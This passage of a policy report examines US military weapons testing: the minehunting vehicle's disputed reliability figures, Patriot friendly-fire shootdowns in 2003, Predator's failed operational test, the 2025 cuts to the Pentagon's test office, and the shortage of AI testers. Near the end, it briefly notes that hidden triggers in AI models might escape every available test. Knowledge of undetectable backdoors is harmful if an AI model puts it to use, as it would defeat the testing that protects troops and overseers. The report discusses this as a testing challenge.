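| Version 4.0, before the improvements | 44.4 hours | 21.8 hours |
| Version 4.2, autumn 2013 | 192.5 hours | 31.3 hours |
| Version 6.0, partial results from 2015 | 39 hours | 25.0 hours |

DOT&E's *FY14 Navy Programs* calls the Navy's reliability analysis "fundamentally flawed". Counting analysis time might make sense for measuring how long the whole minehunting team can work between breakdowns, but it doesn't measure how long the vehicle runs at sea. The Navy had a strong reason to prefer the higher number, since passing 75 hours met the Pentagon's condition and brought the program closer to restarting production. That does not mean anyone falsified data, because officials under such pressure can raise the number just by deciding doubtful cases in the program's favour.

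The next big trial took place aboard the USS Independence from April to August 2015. The system ran for 265.7 hours and failed 17 times. The vehicle caused 15 of those failures, so it averaged 17.7 hours between failures (80% confidence interval 12.5 to 25.8 hours). This result fits DOT&E's earlier figure far better than the Navy's, but it doesn't prove that the Navy miscounted in 2013, because the trial used a newer version operating from a ship instead of the shore. By then the Navy's preliminary estimate had dropped to 39 hours, below its figure from before the improvement program.

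The two offices now roughly agreed on the numbers but still interpreted them differently. The Navy accepted that the vehicles broke down too often but believed they could still do their mission. DOT&E flatly rejected this. The ship had launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them only 18 times. With four vehicles, it averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the pace the Navy had planned. Maintenance staff on shore had worked more than 4,000 hours to support about 108 hours of minehunting.

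In USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach* (2016), Lockheed Martin, which built the vehicle, blamed most of the failures on maintenance, vehicle configuration and the difficulty of integrating the vehicle with the ship's other equipment. It also said the system had found mines faster than required. DOT&E had already explained that a system could meet that requirement and still be too slow, because the required search rate set no limit on false alarms and left out the time needed for planning, travelling to the search area and recovering from breakdowns. According to DOT&E, the system could meet every key requirement and still not support the ship's mission. Lockheed Martin was judging the sonar's search against the written requirement, while DOT&E was measuring how long a crew would need to clear a minefield.

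In August 2015 the Navy still planned to restart production the next year, and Defense News' *Official* (2015) put the price of two new development vehicles at about $31 million each. That month, DOT&E warned that reliability had stopped improving nearly a decade earlier. Senators John McCain and Jack Reed then urged the Navy to consider alternatives rather than let "the inertia of the status quo" carry the program into production, according to USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015).

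The Navy ordered an independent review in September and stopped buying vehicles in February 2016. The Pentagon cancelled the program in March. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled* reports that the Pentagon kept the 10 vehicles already delivered, out of as many as 54 planned, and that a senior official said this saved $750 million. The program's budgets up to 2014 had totalled about $683 million. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, said that the sensors worked very well and that earlier rapid prototyping would probably have led the Navy to a different vehicle sooner.

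Most of the recorded failures involved hydraulics, radios, cables and other hardware, not the vehicle's decisions. An autonomous system's decisions would be easier to dispute. If the Army's drone turns back because of a flock of birds, the program office could record a sensible choice while the testers record a failed mission. They could avoid some of these disputes by writing the scoring rules before the first flight and naming someone outside both groups to settle doubtful cases.

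### Do testers slow programs down?

Program offices also have complaints about testers. One manager told GAO in the 2000 study that testers, backed by regulations, had insisted on testing against requirements that the weapon's users had since dropped. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 1999 that some testers avoided early involvement for fear of losing their independence. In GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), military officials complained that DOT&E asked for more testing than they needed and took too long to approve plans. Sometimes its working-level staff agreed to a plan that their superiors then rejected.

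Critics have used such complaints to argue for limits on DOT&E. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* describes proposals, many written by industry, to make the office consider cost and schedule before it asks for more realistic tests.

Caution extends beyond testers. A 2025 survey asked acquisition staff how policies helped or hampered their use of AI and other modern tools, and the answers were mostly negative. Staff mentioned a risk-averse culture, rigid processes, outdated computer systems, inflexible funding and a poor understanding of AI. The question was about tools for their own work, not weapon tests, so the answers cannot show that testers delay autonomous weapons. They do suggest that removing test requirements would leave many other obstacles to new technology.

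Congress asked GAO to examine the complaint against testers. GAO asked military officials which of the 454 programs DOT&E oversaw between the 2010 and 2014 fiscal years had significant disputes with the office. They named 42, fewer than one in ten. GAO studied ten of the most serious cases and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in every one. Only three of the disputes had large actual or potential effects on cost or schedule.

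Other figures in the study suggest that testing is rarely a major cause of delay. DOT&E approved 620 test documents in those years and disapproved 14. A review that the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, costs or delays. DOT&E's study of 78 programs found that operational testing accounted for about 1% of a program's total cost on average.

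This is strong evidence against the claim that testing generally holds back weapons programs, but it does not fully refute the complaint. A testing office can delay a plan until the program changes it, and the final approval won't show that there was a dispute. GAO relied on officials to identify significant disputes and did not add up the cost of ordinary delays across all 454 programs. An average cost of 1% can also mean a large bill in the year of the test, when most of the development money has been spent.

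The three expensive disputes involved real trade-offs. DOT&E wanted the Navy to equip an uncrewed ship with a new destroyer's radar and combat system, because firing realistic missiles at a crewed ship would be too dangerous. Early estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, though DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. DOT&E also wanted to set off an underwater explosion near a new aircraft carrier before the ship's first deployment. That could have delayed the deployment by one to six months, but the Navy's original plan to test the next carrier instead meant waiting five to seven years. The third dispute concerned facilities for testing the F-35's electronic warfare equipment.

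Testers do not always want more testing. In 2014 DOT&E refused to approve an operational assessment of the minehunting system because the Navy planned to field a different version, which made the assessment "a wasted effort". The program office agreed that it would learn little from it.

Testers nevertheless have an incentive that conflicts with the manager's. Programs pay most of the cost of operational tests, while DOT&E must make sure they are adequate. A test official does not have to find the money for another month of flights, and may be blamed for not requesting them if the weapon later fails in a way they would have revealed. Waiting another month for a useful weapon also harms soldiers, but that harm appears in neither the program's budget nor the test report.

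## Earlier automated weapons that were fielded despite test findings

Even when testers and program managers agree on a bad test result, it prevents accidents only if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as engineers who can change the design, officials who can restrict its use, or trainers who can teach crews when to doubt the weapon. The US Army used its Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war after exercises going back to 1988 had shown that it could target friendly aircraft, and Patriot crews shot down two. The US sent the Predator drone to Afghanistan in 2001 just as the Pentagon's operational test office judged it neither effective nor suitable, and the drone proved so useful there that the next budget funded more.

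### How Patriot chooses a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two operators watch a display. The computer classifies each object the radar detects by its flight path and other characteristics. It may label the object an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

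Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace than Safeguard did, so its computer has more chances to misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

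In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. The war left the Army confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about heavy reliance on automation in air defence and raised the matter with Patriot's developers and trainers, but "got nowhere".

### Three incidents in Iraq

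In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Tornado's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence.

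The RAF board found several other contributing factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to its headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

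It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The RAF board put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably the better one for this incident.

A few days later, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to UPI (2003), the *Washington Post* had reported that the crew left the system in automatic mode while taking cover from artillery.

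By then, commanders were keeping the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made its launchers ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, locked on to a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

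During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews in US units engaged 11 targets, two of which (18%) were friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft in about 20,500 flights. At that average rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of ending without a shooting. Exercises had nevertheless exposed the danger, because their planners filled the airspace with friendly aircraft or jammed the signals that identify them.

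### What exercises and tests had shown

UPI traced the record to the 1988 Green Flag exercise, which retired Marine major Jeffrey Chlebowski had studied for a master's thesis. Boese obtained details of two later exercises from the US Joint Forces Command for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

| Exercise or test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1988, with identification signals and radio jammed | Batteries "fired on" friendly jets that strayed into missile zones 50% of the time |
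| 1988, with identification signals restored | The rate fell to 6% |
| August 1993, with aircraft and air defences sharing airspace | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated friendly fire, according to the National Research Council |
| March 2000 | Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice |
| April 2002 | Patriot carried out simulated attacks on friendly forces by mistake |

The Army's lessons-learned centre acknowledged after the invasion that electronic identification was unreliable and that earlier tests in the region had shown this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes its briefing: "There are too many points of failure." The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that a weakness seen in so many training exercises had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

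These exercises mostly show crews failing to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, whereas in Iraq in 2003 the computer reported missiles. Hawley's 2007 review gives a closer parallel. It reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's computer misclassifying the objects it tracked, but does not state how often.

An order to ignore aircraft could not have protected a Tornado that Patriot's computer had labelled a missile. Philip Coyle, a former director of the operational test office, asked why Patriots were targeting any aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, but Patriot was already assigned to engage only missiles.

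A longer wait before firing would have been hard to adopt for the same reason: a crew that believes a missile will arrive in a minute cannot spend that minute waiting. Researchers told a 1995 testing workshop that, in a simulation, crews who waited 60 seconds before firing would cut friendly fire by 86% without letting more enemy aircraft through. Friendly aircraft in the simulation returned to their expected paths within 79 seconds, while enemy aircraft stayed off them for at least 90 seconds.

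### Where the test findings stopped

Patriot's developers did not fully fix the misclassification problem in later software, according to Hawley's 2007 review. Information about it also did not reach operator training or the Army's written tactics and procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could, and trainers taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

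Hawley traces part of this failure to Army rules. When an operational test reveals a fault in the equipment, the program manager has to produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the equipment to units, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. No equivalent rule applied to faults in training or tactics. The evaluator could report a problem to the commands responsible for training, but judged that it had no authority to make them respond. Tate and Sparrow note that the program manager cannot order changes to training either.

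Some findings were also easy to ignore because of how testers classified them. The Army treated soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than part of the system's performance, and testers often measured it with questionnaires. Operators unfamiliar with new functions may not know what they are missing, so they can give reassuring answers even when they perform poorly. Hawley's team read 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they concentrated on matters such as displays and controls. Officials often dismissed more serious problems as isolated training issues to fix later, and most never got fixed.

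In 2006, the Army tested new software that addressed many of the problems from Iraq, along with a new coordination centre that would give battalion staff more information before they fired. In the months before the test, Hawley's team saw the test unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, crews still shot at friendly aircraft far too often, and planners rewrote parts of the script to work around the crews' weaknesses.

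After testing, the Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team reported enormous pressure to support a conditional release, which would allow the software to be fielded with a promise to fix the problems later. The request for that release mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

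Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had come to accept that Patriot can be wrong and was teaching operators how to question its classifications. But training had not become substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

### What the investigations established

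The official investigations found that Patriot units mistook both aircraft for missiles, but they weighed the causes differently. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board also listed the Patriot's criteria, rules, training and communications as contributing factors.

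Much less is public about the F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary says that two batteries misidentified the jet and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but explains neither. The account of how a false missile led to the order to the launchers and then the automatic firing comes from Hawley, who had studied the investigators' documents. Hawley disagreed with the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the officer who gave the order, arguing that the board relied on hindsight and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

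The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls: poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation that did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and training them with confusing scenarios that contained surprises.

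Hawley called the shootings "incidents waiting to happen", the product of years of misplaced trust in automation. This is his interpretation, and he had some interest in being proved right because he had predicted trouble in 1992. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board independently support much of it, as both criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system. But nobody has shown that better use of test findings would have saved either aircraft. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked or the battery had received the missing codes.

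More human control would also have weakened Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles. US crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of use. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting.

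People also find it hard to supervise a machine that is almost always right. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) states that real control requires operators to reason about each decision to fire and not just accept the computer's recommendation. That takes expertise, which operators have few chances to build when the computer does most of the work. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

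### Predator's operational test

The Predator drone began as a technology demonstration and first flew in 1994. It was meant to stay in the air for about a day and send back live video. One system consisted of four aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link and about 82 people. The military had already used it over Kosovo in 1999, before the Air Force ran its main operational test in October 2000. That test measured the unarmed reconnaissance version against the military's own requirements.

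A year later the operational test office (DOT&E) concluded that Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". "Effective" means a system can accomplish its mission with typical users in realistic conditions, and "suitable" means units can keep it working and support it in the field. The first shortfall on the office's list, as quoted in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, was "poor target location accuracy". The office also criticised the drone's communications and its performance in bad weather. AccessWDUN (2002) reported that Predators could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost, and that their cameras could show a target but not locate it precisely enough.

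Predator could fly at 25,000 feet, out of reach of many air defences, but its pictures from that height could be poor. To get better ones, it might have to descend to about 10,000 feet, where it was a slow, easy target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*.

### Why commanders used it anyway

In November 2001 a CIA-operated Predator fired missiles that helped destroy an al-Qaeda leadership compound near Kabul. In his next budget, the president requested $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade existing ones. The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* listed Predator among several drones that had shown "tremendous capability" in recent operations.

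The aircraft also crashed often. AccessWDUN reported in February 2002 that the Air Force had lost one in eight of its Predators in the previous six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine put losses at about 20 since the program began. An Air Force official told the magazine that most had gone down over enemy territory, but this does not show how many the enemy shot down and how many failed on their own.

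The Pentagon had expected such losses. DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, from 1998, calls the drone "attritable" and gives a price of less than $3.5 million per aircraft, so twenty would have cost less than $70 million. At a Pentagon briefing in October 2001, published by FAS, an official explained that the military could accept losing such drones, especially when the alternative was to lose a crewed aircraft or its crew.

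The test office and the commanders could both be right, because the office judged Predator against its requirements, which it did not meet, while commanders compared it with what they already had. For long surveillance over dangerous territory, it was often better. The public record covers Predator's successes better than the missions it missed because of rain or a failed radio link, so it is hard to say how much the shortfalls affected operations.

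The military also found ways around some of the Predator's weaknesses. In 2001 the Air Force reported a trial in which a Predator found a target, marked it with a laser and fired a Hellfire missile at it, according to FlightGlobal. A missile that follows a laser spot does not need precise coordinates, so the Predator's poor accuracy in locating targets mattered less. Later Predators had wings that released de-icing fluid. Other weaknesses, including the unencrypted video link, lasted much longer.

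Arming Predator also made the October 2000 test less relevant, because the Air Force had tested it as a reconnaissance aircraft. A location error that had previously mislabelled a picture could now contribute to an attack on the wrong building if the crew passed the coordinates to a bomber, so anyone responsible for the safety of those attacks still needed the earlier performance finding.

The Reaper, Predator's larger successor, did better. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2011) describes it as effective in its strike role and suitable after its 2009 test, although that test did not assess its role in searching for targets. The makers had built a more capable armed drone, but this does not show that they had fixed every fault in the Predators already in use.

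Predator's success did not show that the military could generally ignore the test office. In fiscal year 2004, DOT&E reported on 14 systems and found seven unsuitable and two ineffective. It warned that the military was buying many systems before testing was complete, and so giving troops equipment whose limits nobody could objectively define. By contrast, Predator's wartime users had a completed test and a list of faults.

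### Why Predator's limits were easier to live with

Predator crews could discover many of the aircraft's limits themselves. They could see rain in the forecast and blurred video on the screen, and they knew when they had lost the radio link. Patriot operators depended much more on what testers had found and trainers had passed on, because a false missile on a Patriot display looks the same as a real one. They could work for years without seeing a serious misclassification, then have a minute or less to recognise their first.

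The two systems' failures also affected different people. When a Predator crashed in bad weather, the Air Force usually lost an inexpensive aircraft, but Patriot's misclassified tracks led it to kill people in other units, who had no say in how the Army ran its batteries. A commander can reasonably accept a known risk to equipment but needs much better evidence before accepting a risk to friendly pilots.

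The Patriot case is therefore good evidence for Tate's view that performance findings must reach the people responsible for safety, and it also shows that they must reach trainers. The Predator case supports fielding an imperfect system when its users know its limits and can tolerate the failures. Because these are only two cases, both famous for how they turned out, they cannot show how often the military fields systems with known faults without serious consequences.

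### How far the cases apply to more autonomous weapons

Patriot in automatic mode could choose and attack a target without further human input, and in that respect it was close to an autonomous weapon. But because people had written the criteria its computer used, the RAF board could identify those for anti-radiation missiles as too broad and say that programmers should have narrowed them. A neural network that made the same mistake might have had no such rule to find or correct. The Army's difficulty in passing on what it knew about Patriot came from its organisation, and more complex software would not make such knowledge easier to pass on.

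Predator is a weaker guide to autonomous systems. Pilots on the ground flew it with a stick and rudder, and people interpreted its pictures. It had some automatic functions but did little of the perceiving, reasoning and selecting that Tate and Sparrow treat as autonomy. Most of its known shortfalls concerned weather, sensors and communications, which testers could list and crews could plan around.

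The Army's reconnaissance drone might have a similar list, with a maximum wind speed and a warning about fog. But if the drone selects its own route, it may fly into fog after its operator has stopped watching, so its software would need to recognise the fog and turn the drone back. Retraining the software could also make the list out of date, and operators who had learned the old limits would have no reason to expect new ones. Someone would have to retest the drone and tell its operators what had changed before they next flew it.

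## Independent test oversight and the pressure to field faster

The Army's own testers could retest a drone after it is changed, but they belong to the service that wants to buy it. The Pentagon's operational test office exists to give the defense secretary and Congress a second opinion from outside the services. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff by at least two-thirds, while the Pentagon was looking for faster ways to buy weapons.

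### Why Congress created the office

Before 1983 the services tested their own weapons and reported the results. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) recounts the complaint that these reports were too optimistic and missed serious flaws. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create an independent test office, DOT&E. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) names two of the scandals that led to its creation: the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

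The Army had rushed the Sergeant York gun into production after too little developmental testing. According to Jones, it misidentified the exhaust fans on a latrine as enemy aircraft and fired at them. The new office judged the gun ineffective, and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

Congress gave the office its own budget line and a director who reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress. But while the office can reject a test plan, it cannot block a purchase, so officials can still buy a weapon it has judged ineffective, as they did with Predator.

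The office therefore depends heavily on people reading its reports. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The press covers its annual report and Congress pays attention, so the services have a reason to fix what the office criticises. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the same influence.

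### Why integrated testing needs a view across programs

A program manager is responsible for one system, and a service's testers mostly see that service's equipment. Suppose an Army drone and a Navy drone boat use the same company's software to detect obstacles. If Army testers find that a certain kind of jamming makes the software miss obstacles, the Navy program may never hear about it. An office that oversees both programs can ask the Navy to repeat the test.

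Some faults appear only when systems work together. *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission that fails because one drone cannot connect through one network under one particular condition. The drone and the network could each have passed their own tests. Schmidt and Guertin both directed the operational test office, so they have a stake in its reputation, but they also know what it used to check.

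The office also brings together some of the evidence that other organisations keep apart. It considers both whether a weapon can do its job and whether it can survive cyber attacks, so someone outside the program can compare a drone's flight results with the results of an attack on its software. This falls short of the integration Tate wanted, because safety boards and cybersecurity officials still make their own decisions.

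Over four decades the office took on a lot of work that its founding law did not require. It ran joint programs on munitions and aircraft survivability, improved simulations and wrote guidance on testing AI and autonomous systems. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it also looked for new testing technologies because the services lacked the people to do so. Much of this work was useful for autonomy, but an order to return to statutory duties put the work at risk.

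### The May 2025 reorganisation

On 27 May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The order limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended contractor support within seven days. After a 60-day adjustment period, the director could ask the deputy defense secretary for more money.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes Hegseth's statement that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to its intended oversight role and place more trust in the services.

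The office had been spending almost $400 million a year, less than 0.3% of the more than $150 billion that the Pentagon spends on research, development and testing. The cuts took a large share of the office's budget but saved the Pentagon very little, so the case for them depends more on whether the office was delaying useful weapons.

Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cited unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, had partly triggered the decision. The official explanation does not mention this, and no public document confirms it.

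The Pentagon also has not published the analysis behind the reorganisation. Warren and Norcross asked for it in August 2026, along with the source of the $300 million estimate. Congress had ordered a report on how the changes affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law. As of May 2026, the office had still not submitted that report, according to Military Times.

### What the Government Accountability Office measured

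GAO examined the reorganisation between January and June 2026. Its figures for authorised civilian posts show a deep cut and a partial recovery:

| Area of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
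| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office may have been larger before the cuts than the table shows, since the table may leave out some parts of it. Breaking Defense and Military Times both cite GAO's review for a figure of 126 authorised posts before the cuts, and Breaking Defense reports that 106 of them were filled. By either count, the office had regained only a minority of the posts it lost.

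After the cuts, cyber assessment got back almost all its posts, while land warfare kept about a quarter. Military Times reports that the office also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The review of an Army drone that uses machine learning could therefore have lost people who knew ground operations and others who knew the technology.

The number of programs on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Staff cuts may have contributed, but some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. POGO (2026) reports a similar fall, from 251 to 152.

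The remaining staff still had more to do. The number of programs per post rose by 29%, from about three (265 programs for 89 posts) to almost four (173 for 45). If the office started with 126 posts instead of 89, the increase is about 83%. This is a rough measure of workload because it counts authorised posts, not people at work, ignores military staff and contractors, and treats all programs alike although they differ greatly in size.

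Contractors had done much of the technical analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at between 100 and 200. They included staff of IDA, where Tate worked on autonomous systems. IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. The two-month loss of access to those data, described earlier, came when remaining staff were trying to take over programs from colleagues who had left.

GAO also interviewed the office's action officers, who assess individual programs. They said they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that they identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The drone's reviewers might have plenty of flight data but nobody who could judge whether the jamming in the test was realistic.

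The office also lost some of its standing. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, which put them roughly level with a two-star general. Action officers one rank lower now do those jobs on top of their own. These more junior officials can find the same faults but may have more trouble persuading a general to delay a weapon because of them.

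### Rapid pathways as a way round testing

Even if fully staffed, the office would have no guaranteed role in middle-tier programs, which fall outside its formal mandate. Congress gave it $10.6 million in 2024 to monitor more of them. In February 2026, 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs were on its oversight list.

Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier pathway, and other rapid prototyping, to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements. They were describing a risk, and the low share of middle-tier programs on the oversight list does not prove that any service has done so. Many of these programs may be too small to justify a Pentagon-level review. A program off the list can still go through its own service's tests, but without an outside check on whether those tests are hard enough.

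The services' own testing may be getting weaker too. Warren and Norcross asked how the Pentagon was accounting for the services' reductions in their test capabilities. If both the service testers and the office have fewer people, a fast program could pass both reviews with each group assuming the other was thorough.

Hegseth made speed the explicit priority in November 2025, when he announced the acquisition reform that created portfolio acquisition executives. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech quoted by Military Times. The reasoning is that the Pentagon should accept more failed or wasteful programs so that soldiers do not fight without equipment they need. This trade works when testing reveals which programs have failed, but if a drone reaches soldiers with an unknown fault, they bear the risk instead of the buyer.

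The department's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same priority to AI, treating slow testing, certification and cybersecurity authorisation as barriers to remove. It also provides for waivers of requirements not set by law. The law requires operational testing of major programs, so officials cannot waive it this way. Oversight of a drone acquired through the middle-tier pathway rests mostly on policy, so it has less protection.

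In July 2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A manager who oversees many drone programs could notice that two share a faulty component, or require suppliers to make their software work together. But because a portfolio manager's job is to deliver equipment, the post could help integrate testing without providing an independent judgement of the results.

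### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 showed why somebody has to test how products from different companies work together. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. The two boats came from different companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

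Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

These accidents show that a safety problem can arise at the interface between two suppliers' software. A team that tested each boat's engine, hull and navigation separately could have missed it. The accidents do not show that the cuts to the test office caused harm, because they happened within weeks of the cuts and during tests, which are supposed to reveal faults before a system enters service.

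The Navy kept using drone boats. In June 2026 Defense One reported that one had rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea, apparently the first such rescue. One success is not enough to estimate how often the boats stall or accelerate unexpectedly.

### The shortage of people who can test AI

The Pentagon was short of AI testers well before the reorganisation. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study requested by the Air Force, found that the service had a strong testing tradition but no service-wide group of AI experts and no standard, repeatable way to test AI. Projects had made up their own procedures. Many followed sound commercial practice, but their methods were inconsistent and hard to scale up.

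The Air Force also had nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs with the authority to make the necessary changes across the whole force. The committee recommended appointing a senior official for AI testing with a budget and real powers, surveying existing skills, introducing new training, and setting up a permanent team to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. It also wanted testers with AI expertise to work in operational units, because AI has no clear point at which development ends and operational use begins.

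One of its technical findings is a good reason to test security and performance together. Research suggested that making a model more resistant to deliberate attack often made it perform worse, and nobody understood this trade-off well, even on standard benchmarks. If the drone's developers harden its camera software against misleading patterns, it may miss more real vehicles, and someone would have to decide whether the added security was worth it.

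The committee also noted that much of the research on attacks assumed an attacker had free access to the model, which ordinary military protections would make unlikely. But it found that defences trained against known attacks did not work well against new ones, and that some hidden triggers might escape every available test.

Written guidance has improved since then. In 2023 the operational test office had not published formal, Pentagon-wide guidance on AI testing. By the end of 2025 the department had guidebooks on AI and autonomy that cover many of the committee's topics. But guidance needs people who can apply it, and the autonomy guidebook came out in September 2025, about four months after Hegseth ordered the cuts to the office that might have checked whether programs followed it.

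### The case for a smaller office

Marcus Jones, of the Energetics Technology Center, makes the fullest case for the reorganisation. He writes that program offices sometimes experienced the oversight office as a "black box". They waited a long time for feedback, did not know how much evidence would be enough, and then received demands for tests that nobody had mentioned when the program set its requirements. Some of those demands led to important findings, and others to expensive rework.

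Jones is especially concerned about munitions. New explosives and faster missiles can exceed what Cold War test ranges can measure, and late changes to test requirements add to the cost and delay. He thinks testing is often technically excellent, but the institution around it has been too slow to adopt simulation, continuous testing and shared data. He would move more responsibility for test design to the services and program offices.

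Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, partly agrees. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He called the office burdensome but valuable, and said that Congress saw it as an honest broker.

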